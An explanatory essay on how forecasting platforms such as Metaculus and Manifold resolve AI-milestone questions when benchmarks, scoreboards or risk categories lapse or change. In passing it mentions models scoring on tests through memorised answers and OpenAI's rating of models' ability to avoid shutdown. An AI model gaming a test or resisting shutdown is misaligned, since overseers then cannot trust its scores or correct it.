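A milestone question is easier to resolve when researchers have stopped reporting its test than when the publisher has withdrawn the test. The original Winograd schemas are still online, so anyone can run a current model on them, and an administrator could too if the criteria allowed it. WinoGrande is only partly available. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), the answers to its test set are not public, so researchers report results on the validation set instead. A milestone question that names the test set may therefore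 have no new score, even though papers still publish scores labelled "WinoGrande".

### When the answers may have been in the training data

Levesque's colleagues put the schemas on the web for researchers to use. Language models learn from text on the web, so a model may have seen a question, or even its answer, before it is tested. Researchers call this contamination.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI checked for contamination by comparing its tests with GPT-3's training text, and flagged 45% of the Winograd examples. It inspected the matches and found 132 schemas in the training data, though in a different format from the test. GPT-3 scored 2.6% lower on the unflagged examples, which suggests that contamination helped only a little.

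*An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020) objected that OpenAI's check was too narrow because it counted a question as contaminated only if it shared a run of 13 words with the training data. Near-copies could be missed, and the paper cited work on image recognition in which near-duplicates had significantly affected test scores. Elazar and colleagues attributed the apparent progress on Winograd schemas to leakage from training data, lax marking and leftover clues in the questions. When they corrected for these problems, scores fell significantly, although Kocijan and colleagues point out that this work covered only models with special training for the task, unlike GPT-3.

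OpenAI's figure can't settle the argument. Removing the flagged examples left only about 150, so a 2.6% drop is about four questions, which could be due to chance or a real effect.

Scores on questions that models are unlikely to have seen are better evidence. GLUE's version of the test uses schemas from a previously unreleased collection, and T5, a Google language model, scored 94.5% on it, higher than RoBERTa's score on the public schemas. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found little overlap between WinoGrande and the training data it examined, while some other well-known tests overlapped heavily. Memorised answers were therefore probably not the main reason that models passed. They could still affect the date of a pass, since one fewer correct answer would have left RoBERTa below 90% on the original schemas.

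If a question is only about a score on the public schemas, a pass should count even if the system saw them in training. The schemas had been online since 2011, so forecasters could allow for that risk, and throwing out a score afterwards would change the event they had forecast. If the question writer cares about the ability behind the score, the criteria need to require unpublished test questions.

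Davis wrote 60 schemas for the contest and, as of 2022, had never released them. But with so few questions, luck would matter a lot. A model whose true accuracy is exactly 90% would get the required 54 or more right only about 61% of the time. The schemas would also not stay private for long, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it.

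## When the publisher closes the results or changes the categories

The Winograd schemas are still online, but some publishers take their results down, or keep a name and change what it covers.

### Papers With Code

Papers With Code was a website that linked machine-learning papers to their code and listed the best published score, or "state of the art", on many benchmarks. It was convenient for resolving questions because an administrator could read a record from a single table. Its owner, Meta, shut it down in July 2025. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* dates the closure to 24 or 25 July, when users noticed it. The old address now leads to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the tables survive only as an archive of data files on the code-sharing site GitHub.

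The archive may still be enough to resolve a question about a date before the closure, but it has no later results. One Metaculus question, with 78 forecasters, is about the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, on 14 December 2026. The old tables stop almost 17 months before that date. Such questions can be settled quickly while records are easy to find. Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art object detection performance on COCO be* (2021), about another image benchmark, resolved on 15 February 2023, one day after the date in its headline.

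In May 2026 a member of Hugging Face's open-source team launched a revival of Papers with Code at a new address. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) described it a week later. The new site has the old name and purpose but a different owner and new data. Niels was adding results gradually, starting with the models that Hugging Face's Transformers library supports, and had about 3,000. Transformers runs models that people can download, so the leading commercial models were likely to be missing at first. Anyone can submit a paper, and an AI system then fills in its scores and other details.

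The revival is therefore a new source for a question that cites Papers With Code. Whether it is good enough to replace the old one depends on the benchmark. An administrator could test this by comparing the best scores that the revival and the archive list for the same date before July 2025. If the revival's score is lower, its table is incomplete, and its 2026 figure may also be too low.

### The MATH question

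Metaculus question 11675, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, covers the best score on a collection of mathematics contest problems on each of several dates. It closed on 29 June 2025 and was due to resolve on 29 August, but its scoreboard, Papers With Code, shut between those two dates. In October the question was still waiting for an administrator. One of its dates had resolved, at 69.6%. The median forecasts for the two that had not were 91.1% and 96.8%.

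The closure is probably not the main reason for the delay. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting*, reviewed these forecasts alongside others he had commissioned on the same benchmark. He defines the outcome as the highest credibly claimed accuracy of any machine-learning system that followed certain rules, such as not training on the test questions. The 69.6% came from a research paper, so an administrator could have found it without a scoreboard. A sister question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, the day it closed.

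Deciding which scores count is harder. The paper that reported 69.6% also reported a method that improved the result by about 10%, but Steinhardt excluded it because the system had trained on data that the rules did not allow. Soon afterwards another paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. One commenter on Steinhardt's post noted that the Metaculus text did not rule this out. Another, who had helped to collect the benchmark's human scores, replied that the test was meant to be taken without a calculator. That restriction was in a comment from early 2022 under Barnett's question, and the commenter conceded that it might never have been added to question 11675.

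Within a few months of June 2023 there were three candidates for the record, roughly 15 points apart. The record holder could not have been identified from a table of best scores, because it depended on the rules about tools and training data.

### Retired benchmarks

Sometimes an organisation leaves its results online but stops updating them. Hugging Face retired its Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025. The leaderboard had ranked downloadable language models on the same set of tests, which its maintainers said were becoming obsolete and might push developers in unhelpful directions. Someone using the final ranking to resolve a question about the top score at the end of 2025 could mistake a figure from March for the answer.

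SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from Python software projects, checked by OpenAI's annotators. OpenAI reported its models' scores on it for some time. In February 2026 the company announced that it would stop, because many of the problems that models still failed had faulty tests and because models had seen some of the answers in training. The problems are still public, and other developers can go on reporting scores.

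Flawed test problems affect questions with a threshold near the top of the scale. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gave an 85% chance that a frontier AI system would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed, and found that 87% of all the problems had been solved by at least one model. If 10% cannot be solved without knowing the expected answers, a model that solves all the others scores exactly 90%, just short of the threshold. A model that has memorised the expected answers might pass the flawed problems too. The forecast therefore depends partly on faults in the test, and on whether developers keep publishing scores after one of the largest has called the test unreliable.

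### OpenAI's four risk categories

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to rate how dangerous its models could be. The 2023 version had four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN); persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to improve itself or avoid shutdown. OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical, before and after adding safeguards.

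AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used these ratings in a survey of 421 people. It ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and covered AI progress up to the end of 2025. Four questions were about whether OpenAI would report a pre-safeguards rating higher than that of its o1-preview model.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework. The new version has three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion is no longer among them, and OpenAI said it would handle it through other policies. The four questions then went different ways:

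| Question: will OpenAI report... | Median forecast | Organisers' view in May 2025 | Survey's final answer | On Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or higher on Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Medium or higher on Model Autonomy | 65% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High or higher on CBRN | 30% | Ambiguous | Yes | Unresolved in July 2026 |
| High or higher on Persuasion | 40% | Ambiguous | Not applicable | Unresolved in July 2026 |

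The questions on cybersecurity and model autonomy both resolved Yes because OpenAI reported the ratings before it changed its categories. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) explains that OpenAI had rated Deep Research, its tool for writing research reports, Medium on cybersecurity, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, Medium on autonomy. The wording also helped, because Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* covered any report made by the end of the year. If it had depended on OpenAI's scorecard on 31 December, an administrator would have found no entry for Model Autonomy.

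In May 2025 the organisers expected the CBRN question to resolve as Ambiguous, since the new framework tracks these risks differently. They later resolved it as Yes. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old condition for High, which required a model to help an expert develop a new kind of threat or help someone with basic training create a CBRN threat.

The later answer is reasonable because the new category is narrower. A model that helps a beginner make a biological weapon has also helped them make a CBRN threat, so a High rating under the new framework is good evidence for Yes under the old one, as long as the two thresholds are similar. If no model had reached High on biological and chemical risks, the organisers could not safely have answered No, because a model might still have reached High on nuclear or radiological risks, which OpenAI no longer rated.

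It also meant reading the question as one about what models could do. On a strict reading, the question depended on OpenAI reporting a score for CBRN, a category OpenAI had stopped using.

OpenAI did not report a High rating for persuasion by the deadline, so on a literal reading the answer was No. The survey treated the question as not applicable because OpenAI had stopped rating models on persuasion. A No would have implied that OpenAI had assessed the risk and found it below High.

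Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, was solely in charge of resolving the questions and choosing the scoring method. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* records that he kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason.

Metaculus published the same questions separately. In November 2025, Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* showed a 52% chance of High or higher on Persuasion, seven months after OpenAI had dropped the category. The most likely explanation is that forecasters had not updated their predictions, as these questions drew very few people, with six forecasters on autonomy and eight on cybersecurity. By July 2026, the forecast was 15% for Persuasion and 10% for CBRN, and neither question had resolved. The remaining forecasters seem to have expected No on CBRN, although the identical question in the survey had resolved as Yes.

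The organisers' summary also swaps two of o1-preview's ratings. It lists Low on CBRN and Medium on Cybersecurity, while Epoch AI's table lists Medium on CBRN and Low on Cybersecurity. Epoch AI's table is right, because otherwise "Medium or higher on Cybersecurity" would have been true before anyone made a forecast.

### Scores from part of a test

The survey also covered five benchmarks, and for three of them the final score came from a different set of tasks than the question described.

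Cybench consists of 40 tasks from cybersecurity competitions. Its developers might have updated the tasks, so the survey fixed its question to the original 40. The final score was 82%. Planned Obsolescence, the blog of AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, explains in a footnote that Anthropic had recreated only 39 of the tasks, and that its Claude Opus 4.5 model solved 32 of them. The score on all 40 would have been 80% or 82.5%, depending on whether the model solved the missing task. This difference has no practical effect here because the median forecast was 62%, but it would matter for a yes/no question with a threshold of 81%.

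The gap is more serious for RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems created by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. On each problem, the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1, and the benchmark score is the average across problems. The survey's question was about the "original 7" tasks, but its answer, 1.13, was the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five.

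If Gemini had scored 0 on the two missing tasks, meaning no improvement to the code, the average over all seven would be 5 × 1.13 ÷ 7, or about 0.81. The two tasks with the most room for improvement have estimated maximum scores of 2.53 and 2.51. If those were the missing ones and Gemini had reached both maximums, the average would be 1.53. The true figure is probably much closer to 1.13 than to either extreme, but the median forecast of 1.1 looks more precise than the evidence allows. Epoch AI also thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better than Gemini if METR had tested them, so the best model may be missing.

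OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, has kept its name while its developers continuously update it. A July 2025 update changed most of the tasks, and the developers have since reworded the instructions for another 10%. About 10% of the tasks rely on live data from the web. The best score for 2025 was 72.6%, while human testers had scored 72.4% on the original version. A question about when AI would beat the human score on OSWorld could have resolved on that 0.2-point margin, although the people and the program had taken substantially different tests.

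### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is probably the best-known example of a measure whose contents change. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. A model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task much sooner than a person would.

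The measurement has three steps:

1. Time skilled people on each task, or estimate the time where there is no successful attempt to go by.
2. Have the model attempt each task, typically eight times, and mark each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. Fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve as

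*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *h* and β are chosen to fit the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1 and natural logarithms, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon.

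The horizon is therefore an estimate that depends on which tasks are in the set, how long people took on them, and how METR fits the curve. All three can change the result, and METR changed its tasks and its fitting in 2026:

- **January.** Version 1.1 had about 230 tasks, compared with 170 in the original paper. METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and moved to different testing software. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error.
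- **February.** The new set was already close to saturation. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that it needed longer tasks.
- **By March.** METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. 4o4 AI's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reports that this cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less.
- **November.** METR added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes. On the new tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

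Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows this effect. In January the longest reported horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon that METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours. Cotra acknowledged that METR would need new tasks to measure a horizon that long, and that these would change the mix of tasks. Cotra's 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately, which implied about a one-in-five chance that METR would not give a usable number. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March the forecast already looked too low.

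A question such as "When will METR's time horizon pass 24 hours?" then has several possible answers. On the November tasks, a public model had passed 24 hours by 20 November 2026. On the original tasks, the date can't be known, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives figures for that version only for models released up to November 2025. Version 1.1 had too few long tasks to measure a 24-hour horizon well. METR also warns on the same page that it may measure a model some time after its release, or skip it, so even within a single version the release date and the date of METR's report can be months apart.

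It is possible to estimate how far a change in method moves the date. If horizons double every *T* months and a new method multiplies them all by *r*, the date at which they pass any given length moves by *T* × log₂ *r* months. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how sensitive the horizons are to the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact:

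| Change | Effect on horizons | Effect on the date of passing a given length |
|---|---|---|
| METR's correction to its curve-fitting | Up to 20% shorter | Up to 1.2 months later |
| Taking account of people's failed attempts | 28–47% longer | 1.3–2.0 months earlier |
| A consistent error in human times, as large as the typical difference between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter | 4.3 months earlier or later |

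These shifts are small for a question that runs for a decade, but they could decide a yes/no question due at the end of the year. They can also reverse an answer. If METR reports a horizon of 25 hours and a later correction cuts it by 20%, to 20 hours, a question with a threshold between those figures that resolved on the first report would look wrong.

Doubling times changed less, by under 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that affects all the horizons equally leaves the trend unchanged. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would affect long horizons more than short ones, but this is untested.

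New tasks can also change the apparent pace of progress. A LessWrong post on version 1.1, *METR time horizons*, put recent progress at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and noted that METR's estimates of the pace had risen with the update. Some of that speed may come from the measure itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Anyone who predicted a 24-hour horizon by extending the early trend in a straight line would have relied on the easiest part of the scale.

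### Signs of a change

Most of these changes leave traces that an administrator or forecaster can check in a few minutes:

| Change | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Scoreboard closed | The link leads to a different site, or the newest entry is many months old. A site with the old name has a new address or owner. |
| Benchmark retired | Developers' announcements of new models leave the score out, or the owner's results omit the latest models. |
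| Categories changed | The publisher's latest document has a new version number, or the category named in the question does not appear in it. |
| Only part of the test run | A footnote gives a smaller number of tasks than the question does. |
| Tasks or method changed | The publisher gives two figures for the same model, has a log of updates, or reports a new total number of tasks. |

One run through Cybench's 40 tasks can only produce a multiple of 2.5%, so a reported 82% is a reason to check the footnotes for how it was calculated.

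## Deciding what to do with an open question whose source has lapsed

When a source lapses while its question is still open, an administrator can take the steps below, which combine Metaculus' rules with the repairs Gil suggests for badly specified questions. The early steps keep the question closest to what people forecast on, so it makes sense to try them first.

1. Read the criteria. If they cover the lapse, follow them.
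2. If they don't, decide whether the question is about the source itself or about the truth that the source was supposed to report.
3. If it is about the truth, look for a functional equivalent.
4. If it is unclear how the text applies, clarify it while people can still change their forecasts.
5. If the text is beyond repair, close the question and open a better one.
6. If no answer would be fair, leave the question unscored.

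### Reading the criteria

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, since forecasters accept them as the basis for their scores. A clause that covers the lapse should therefore decide how the question resolves. For example, Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* concerns a Turing test run by Long Bets, a site for long-term public wagers. Its criteria allow an equivalent test if Long Bets no longer exists, and moderators may agree on an answer or cancel the market if the result is unclear. Bettors could take these terms into account beforehand.

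Following a clause can still hurt people who read only the question's headline. It can also produce an answer that everybody knows is wrong, as when Tradesports settled its North Korean missile contract as No even though a missile had been launched.

If the criteria don't say what happens when the source lapses, the next step is to decide whether the question is about what the source reports or about the underlying fact. Metaculus says the author's intention is often unclear. A useful test is whether the event could happen without the organisation. For example, the temperature in 2021 didn't depend on NASA staying open, but winning a Loebner medal requires the Loebner Prize to be running.

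If the administrator decides that the question is about whether the milestone was reached, forecasters who read the wording closely and allowed for the organisation closing can lose out, while deciding that it is about the source can penalise those who were right about AI but gave no thought to the organisation. Most people who forecast on AI milestones are probably thinking about AI, so Metaculus' default of tracking the truth should disappoint fewer of them.

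### Looking for a functional equivalent

When a question's source lapses or is in error, Metaculus' administrators make a "best effort" to find a functional equivalent, or they may annul the question. The question's writer can override this default by tying the question to the source's own publications or by stating that it resolves as Ambiguous if the source disappears.

Replacing the source lets forecasters still get a score on roughly the event they had in mind. The danger is that the administrator chooses the new source after the results are in. On the MATH question, the three candidates for the record were about 15 points apart, so the choice of source determined the answer. An administrator can reduce this risk by comparing how well the candidates matched the old source while it still worked, before looking at their latest figures. If two candidates match equally well but give different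 answers, neither is a functional equivalent of the old one.

Metaculus has a separate rule for a source that survives but changes its method. If the administrators judge the change to be minor, they use the new figures. If it is substantial, they generally use figures from the old method, or another credible source whose estimates were similar. If neither exists, they annul the question. Metaculus sets no threshold for "minor". It gives the example of a website whose estimate of the 2021 homicide rate would go from 5.0 to 5.8 per 100,000 people if it switched to another source, but does not say whether that change is minor or substantial.

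METR's time horizon would be a hard case under this rule. The January 2026 update moved most figures by less than their margins of error, so an administrator could reasonably call it minor. METR's addition of much longer tasks in November is harder to call minor. Figures on the original tasks exist only for models released up to November 2025, so a question about a later model would need another source with similar estimates, which may not exist.

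Sometimes no replacement source can be found. A Metaculus question about the average cost of a ransomware kit in 2022 relied on a yearly report by Microsoft, and that year's report left the figure out. The administrators looked for another source, found none, and resolved the question as Ambiguous.

### Clarifying the text or starting again

When Metaculus changes an open question, it usually records the edit on the question's page and in the comments. A clarification is easiest to defend if forecasters have time to respond and nobody yet knows which answer it favours.

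The question on the "silver" Turing test is already closed to new forecasts, so forecasters could not respond to a ruling on what counts as a pass. The middle half of its forecasts on Metaculus ran from 40% to 75%. A forecaster at 40% who had the contest in mind and one at 75% who was thinking of chatbots in general might have agreed entirely about the technology, but a ruling now would decide which of them scores well.

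Metaculus limits the harm to people who have stopped following a question. By default, it withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. That helps little on long questions, because a forecast on a 50-year question stays in place for five years.

Gil thinks a platform may be able to make a reasonable edit without much trouble when a question has few forecasters, runs for a short time and has no large sums at stake, though the edit may still disadvantage someone who relied on the old text. Some platforms have reserved the right to edit. Many prediction questions on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX included a term allowing it to change the specification at any time. Gil argues that this can work if people trust whoever makes the changes and the question had a clear purpose from the start.

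If the text needs more than a clarification, the platform can open a new question. It then has three ways to deal with the old one:

- **Invalidate it.** Gil recommends this when the question is very ambiguous or incoherent. Forecasters lose the work they put in.
- **Keep both open.** Nobody loses anything, but two similar questions divide forecasters' attention and may confuse readers.
- **Close the old one early and score it on its old terms.** Forecasters get the points they earned, and everyone can move to the better question.

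Closing a question early works only if its original terms still produce an answer. That is possible for a question about a saturated benchmark whose scores are still public, but not for one about the winner of a contest that nobody held.

Keeping a question open after its source has lapsed can also distort the forecast. Metaculus had a question on whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022. Some entered in February, probably more than 100, but the evidence was not clear enough to settle the question. The administrators decided that they could not wait for a clearer event, because the doubt about February had ruled out No. With only Yes or Ambiguous left, forecasters would have had a reason to put Yes as high as possible. The same would happen with a yes/no question about a discontinued contest if forecasters knew that administrators would score a revival as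 Yes but void the question otherwise.

### Ambiguous or Annulled

Metaculus uses Ambiguous for questions where the facts are unclear, for example because reports conflict or there is no information. This includes cases where an expected data source is no longer available.

Metaculus annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question gives no way to resolve it. It describes three kinds of case. The question may be underspecified, like one on Substack's Google Trends index at the end of 2022, which did not give the date range its answer depended on. Events may overturn one of the question's unstated assumptions. Or there may be no workable way for it to resolve to one of its answers.

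A question may lack a practical way to establish one of its answers. An example is the question of whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023. A prominent report could have established Yes, but establishing No would have taken an impractical amount of research. Metaculus' policy is to annul such a question even if the event happens. Otherwise, experienced forecasters would learn that these questions are scored only when they resolve Yes, and would raise their forecasts accordingly.

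Metaculus introduced the Annulled resolution in April 2023. Before that, it resolved every unscored question as Ambiguous, so readers cannot tell from the label on an older question, such as the one about the 2019/2020 Winograd contest, which kind of failure occurred.

Ambiguous and Annulled still overlap when a source has lapsed. Metaculus lists a missing data source among the reasons for Ambiguous, but its rule on defunct sources mentions annulment. A sensible way to choose between them is to ask whether an answer exists that nobody can find. Ransomware kits had an average cost in 2022 that Microsoft didn't publish, so Ambiguous fits. If a contest did not take place, there is no winner, and Annulled fits better.

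Leaving a question unscored protects forecasters from a bad score caused by someone else's drafting mistake, but it also denies good forecasters their reward. Metaculus is especially reluctant to leave questions unscored when there are prizes. Its *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament* commits it to avoiding both outcomes "to the maximum extent possible".

### The Loebner medal question

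The Loebner Prize had been defunct for two years when Metaculus opened its question on when it would award a silver medal. An explicit clause about the contest ending would have decided how to resolve the question. Without one, there are four candidate resolutions.

**Resolving the question as No** here means "later than 2100". The headline is about an award from a particular organisation, which had stopped giving awards. A forecaster who checked this in 2021 would have put nearly all their probability on "later than 2100", and it seems unfair to deny them the points. But Metaculus settles a question when its criteria have been met or have "conclusively failed", and AISB had never announced that the contest was over. Someone could still revive it before 2100, as Hugging Face's staff revived Papers With Code under its old name.

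The headline's wording and the timing of the results both count against accepting a pass in a substitute contest. The headline mentions "an AI that passes the Turing test", so an administrator could argue that the medal was only a convenient way to recognise a pass, but it also names the prize. Jones and Bergen released their GPT-4.5 results at the end of March 2025, about two weeks after Metaculus resolved the question. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* called it plausible in 2023 that a chatbot could get a perfect score on questions like the 20 that organisers had used to choose finalists in 2018. That would have been a milestone, but those questions only decided who faced the judges.

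The closest precedent for resolving the question as ambiguous is the ransomware question, whose source also stopped providing what was needed and had no replacement. With the medal, though, everybody knew that nobody had won it, and the only real uncertainty was whether the contest might return.

**Annulled.** The question assumed that the contest was still running, and it wasn't. This matches Metaculus' description of an overturned assumption almost exactly.

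The rules therefore favour Annulled, although Metaculus chose Ambiguous in March 2025, almost two years after Annulled became available. Neither outcome is scored, so the choice did not affect the five forecasters, but later readers may take "Ambiguous" to mean that there was a dispute about whether a program had won.

Metaculus has annulled other AI questions, including *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) and *When will an AI program be better than humans*. The first was about a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work, and its 31 forecasters had put the chance at 90%. The second was about making Metaculus forecasts, and its 185 forecasters had a median of August 2032.

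Metaculus could have acted on the medal question earlier. By May 2023 the LessWrong post described the contest as no longer held, yet the question stayed open for another 22 months. Metaculus did not need a replacement, because it had opened its question on a long, adversarial Turing test in 2022.

### Manifold and the dispute over N/A

On Manifold, the person who creates a market usually resolves it, using their own judgement, and moderators overturn the result only in exceptional circumstances. Manifold also allows clarifications more readily than Metaculus, and its *Guidance for running a market* says creators should clarify the criteria when events make the original ones unworkable.

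Manifold can also cancel a market by resolving it as "N/A". Traders get back the mana (play money) they spent. Anyone who sold shares at a profit loses that profit, even if this takes their balance below zero. According to Manifold's *Market details*, an early description of the site, creators could cancel markets themselves. Now only moderators and staff can, and Manifold tells creators not to count on a cancellation.

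Manifold tells its moderators to resolve a market as N/A only as a last resort. If a market has closed without a clear result, they may reopen it. If the criteria seem to have been met but their meaning is in doubt, they try to get the creator to decide, and may wait a couple of months. Failing that, three moderators can settle the market if they all agree on one interpretation. If that fails too, they resolve it as N/A.

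*How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, by Manifold user dreev, makes the case for being reluctant to cancel a market. Cancelling throws away traders' work, and the loss of profits they have already taken "invariably surprises people". Traders who expect cancellations also have less reason to work out the right price.

dreev's most serious objection is that cancelling can reward cheating. Suppose somebody creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets heavily on Yes. If no aliens come, the creator complains that the word "aliens" was unclear and proposes refunding everyone for the sake of fairness. The creator would have won the bet if aliens had come and gets the money back when they don't.

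Ordinary traders can do something similar. Another user, JoshuaWilkes, describes a trader who notices an ambiguity, says nothing, bets on the side with the higher payout and demands N/A if the creator rules the other way. Suppose the trader pays M50 for a share with a 30% chance of returning M100. Without cancellations, the average loss is M20. If complaining gets the trader a refund on 60% of losing bets, the trader instead makes an average profit of M1. dreev is therefore suspicious of demands for N/A.

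The argument for N/A is that any other outcome may be unfair to somebody, and dreev accepts this in some cases. N/A is legitimate if the criteria provide for it, or if a mistake in the criteria makes every possible answer unfair to some traders. Eliza, another user, sometimes says in advance that a question will resolve N/A if an unlikely event unrelated to its point occurs.

The traders in the discussion disagreed about how to resolve a market on Forte, a horse withdrawn from the 2023 Kentucky Derby on the morning of the race. A user called travis wanted N/A, because people betting on a horse usually want to know whether it would win if it ran. Primer thought the answer was clearly No, and expected some traders to say the same even if the organisers had cancelled the whole race. travis replied that it depends on the market's purpose. If a market opens long before the race, whether the horse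 will run is part of what people are predicting.

By that argument, a question about a contest decades away should resolve as No if the contest is discontinued before then. This suits a question about the contest's future, but it is a poor reading of most AI milestone questions, which use the contest to measure progress. Later readers would take a No to mean that AI had failed the test, when nobody had given it the test.

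dreev's rule of thumb works better here. N/A may be the least unfair result if the ambiguity was equally likely to arise whichever way the question turned out. The Loebner Prize ended because its founder died and nobody replaced his money, which would probably have happened however good chatbots were. Cancelling a question about it is therefore fairly safe. Cancelling is more troubling when organisers retire a benchmark because every system passes it, since the cancellation is then most likely when the optimists were right.

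Unlike Metaculus, Manifold can also resolve a yes/no market to a percentage. One participant in the discussion on Manifold recommended this for markets whose creators have vanished, since not knowing the answer is different from the question being void. The percentage could be the market price from before anyone knew that the creator had gone. For a lapsed source, the equivalent would be the last price before news of the lapse. This preserves some reward for good forecasting, but it bases the reward on agreement with the crowd at one moment, and the crowd may have been wrong.

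### When real money is at stake

Cancelling a question is harder for a platform that takes real money. Suppose Ana buys a Yes share for 40 cents and Carla buys the matching No share for 60 cents, so the platform holds one dollar. Ana then sells her share to Ben for 70 cents. If the source lapses and the platform refunds what the two current holders paid, it owes Ben 70 cents and Carla 60 cents, or $1.30 in total. The missing 30 cents is Ana's profit, which she may already have withdrawn. The platform could cover a payment of 50 cents on each share, but Ben would lose 20 cents and Carla 10.

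These platforms therefore have a strong reason to find an answer, and an answer from the formal source is the easiest to defend to someone who has lost money. Polymarket settles disputes through UMA, whose cryptocurrency holders vote on the outcome. According to Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, UMA voters tend to insist on the formal source even when preliminary data look reliable. They are more willing to accept a consensus of credible reports when the outcome is overwhelmingly clear and the market is already trading near 99.8%. That exception is little help when a source lapses while the outcome is still in doubt.

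Some platforms let people make the final decision. Gil reported in 2021 that Polymarket left ambiguous cases to its Markets Integrity Committee. This allows a platform to follow the purpose of a question when its wording doesn't settle the answer, but a corrupt committee member could bet on a market before deciding it.

Augur, another cryptocurrency-based market, let traders buy a contract that paid out if a question turned out to be invalid. Someone who expected a contest to close could buy the contract as protection, and other traders could take a high price as a warning that the question was unsafe. The design could also reward bad questions, and in an old version of Augur scammers made money by creating invalid ones on purpose.

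## What annulment does to scores and to the meaning of a forecast

Forecasters who expect a question to be annulled have a reason to report something other than the chance that AI will reach the milestone, even though annulment gives nobody points and takes none away.

### What a proper score rewards

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they believe. Scoring a forecast by the probability it gave to what happened is not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows why with a fair die. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, but under this rule a forecaster who reports 17% averages 0.72 and one who reports 5% averages 0.80.

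Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithmic rule, which is proper. A forecaster who gives Yes a probability *p* scores ln *p* if the answer is Yes and ln(1 − *p*) if it is No. Both numbers are negative, and closer to zero is better. If the forecaster believes that the chance of Yes is *q*, the expected score is

*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

The expected log score has slope *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) with respect to the reported probability *p*, where *q* is the probability the forecaster believes. The slope is zero when *p* = *q*, so forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. The Baseline score rescales the log score so that a 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. On that scale, someone who believes 80% expects 28 points for reporting 80%, 24 for reporting 70% and 21 for reporting 90%.

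Now suppose the platform may leave the question unscored. Let *a* be the chance that the answer is Yes and the question counts, and *b* the chance that the answer is No and the question counts. In every other case the score is zero whatever the forecaster reported, so the expected score is

*a* ln *p* + *b* ln(1 − *p*)

The best report is now *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). This is P(Yes | scored), the chance of Yes given that the platform scores the question, and it can be far from P(Yes).

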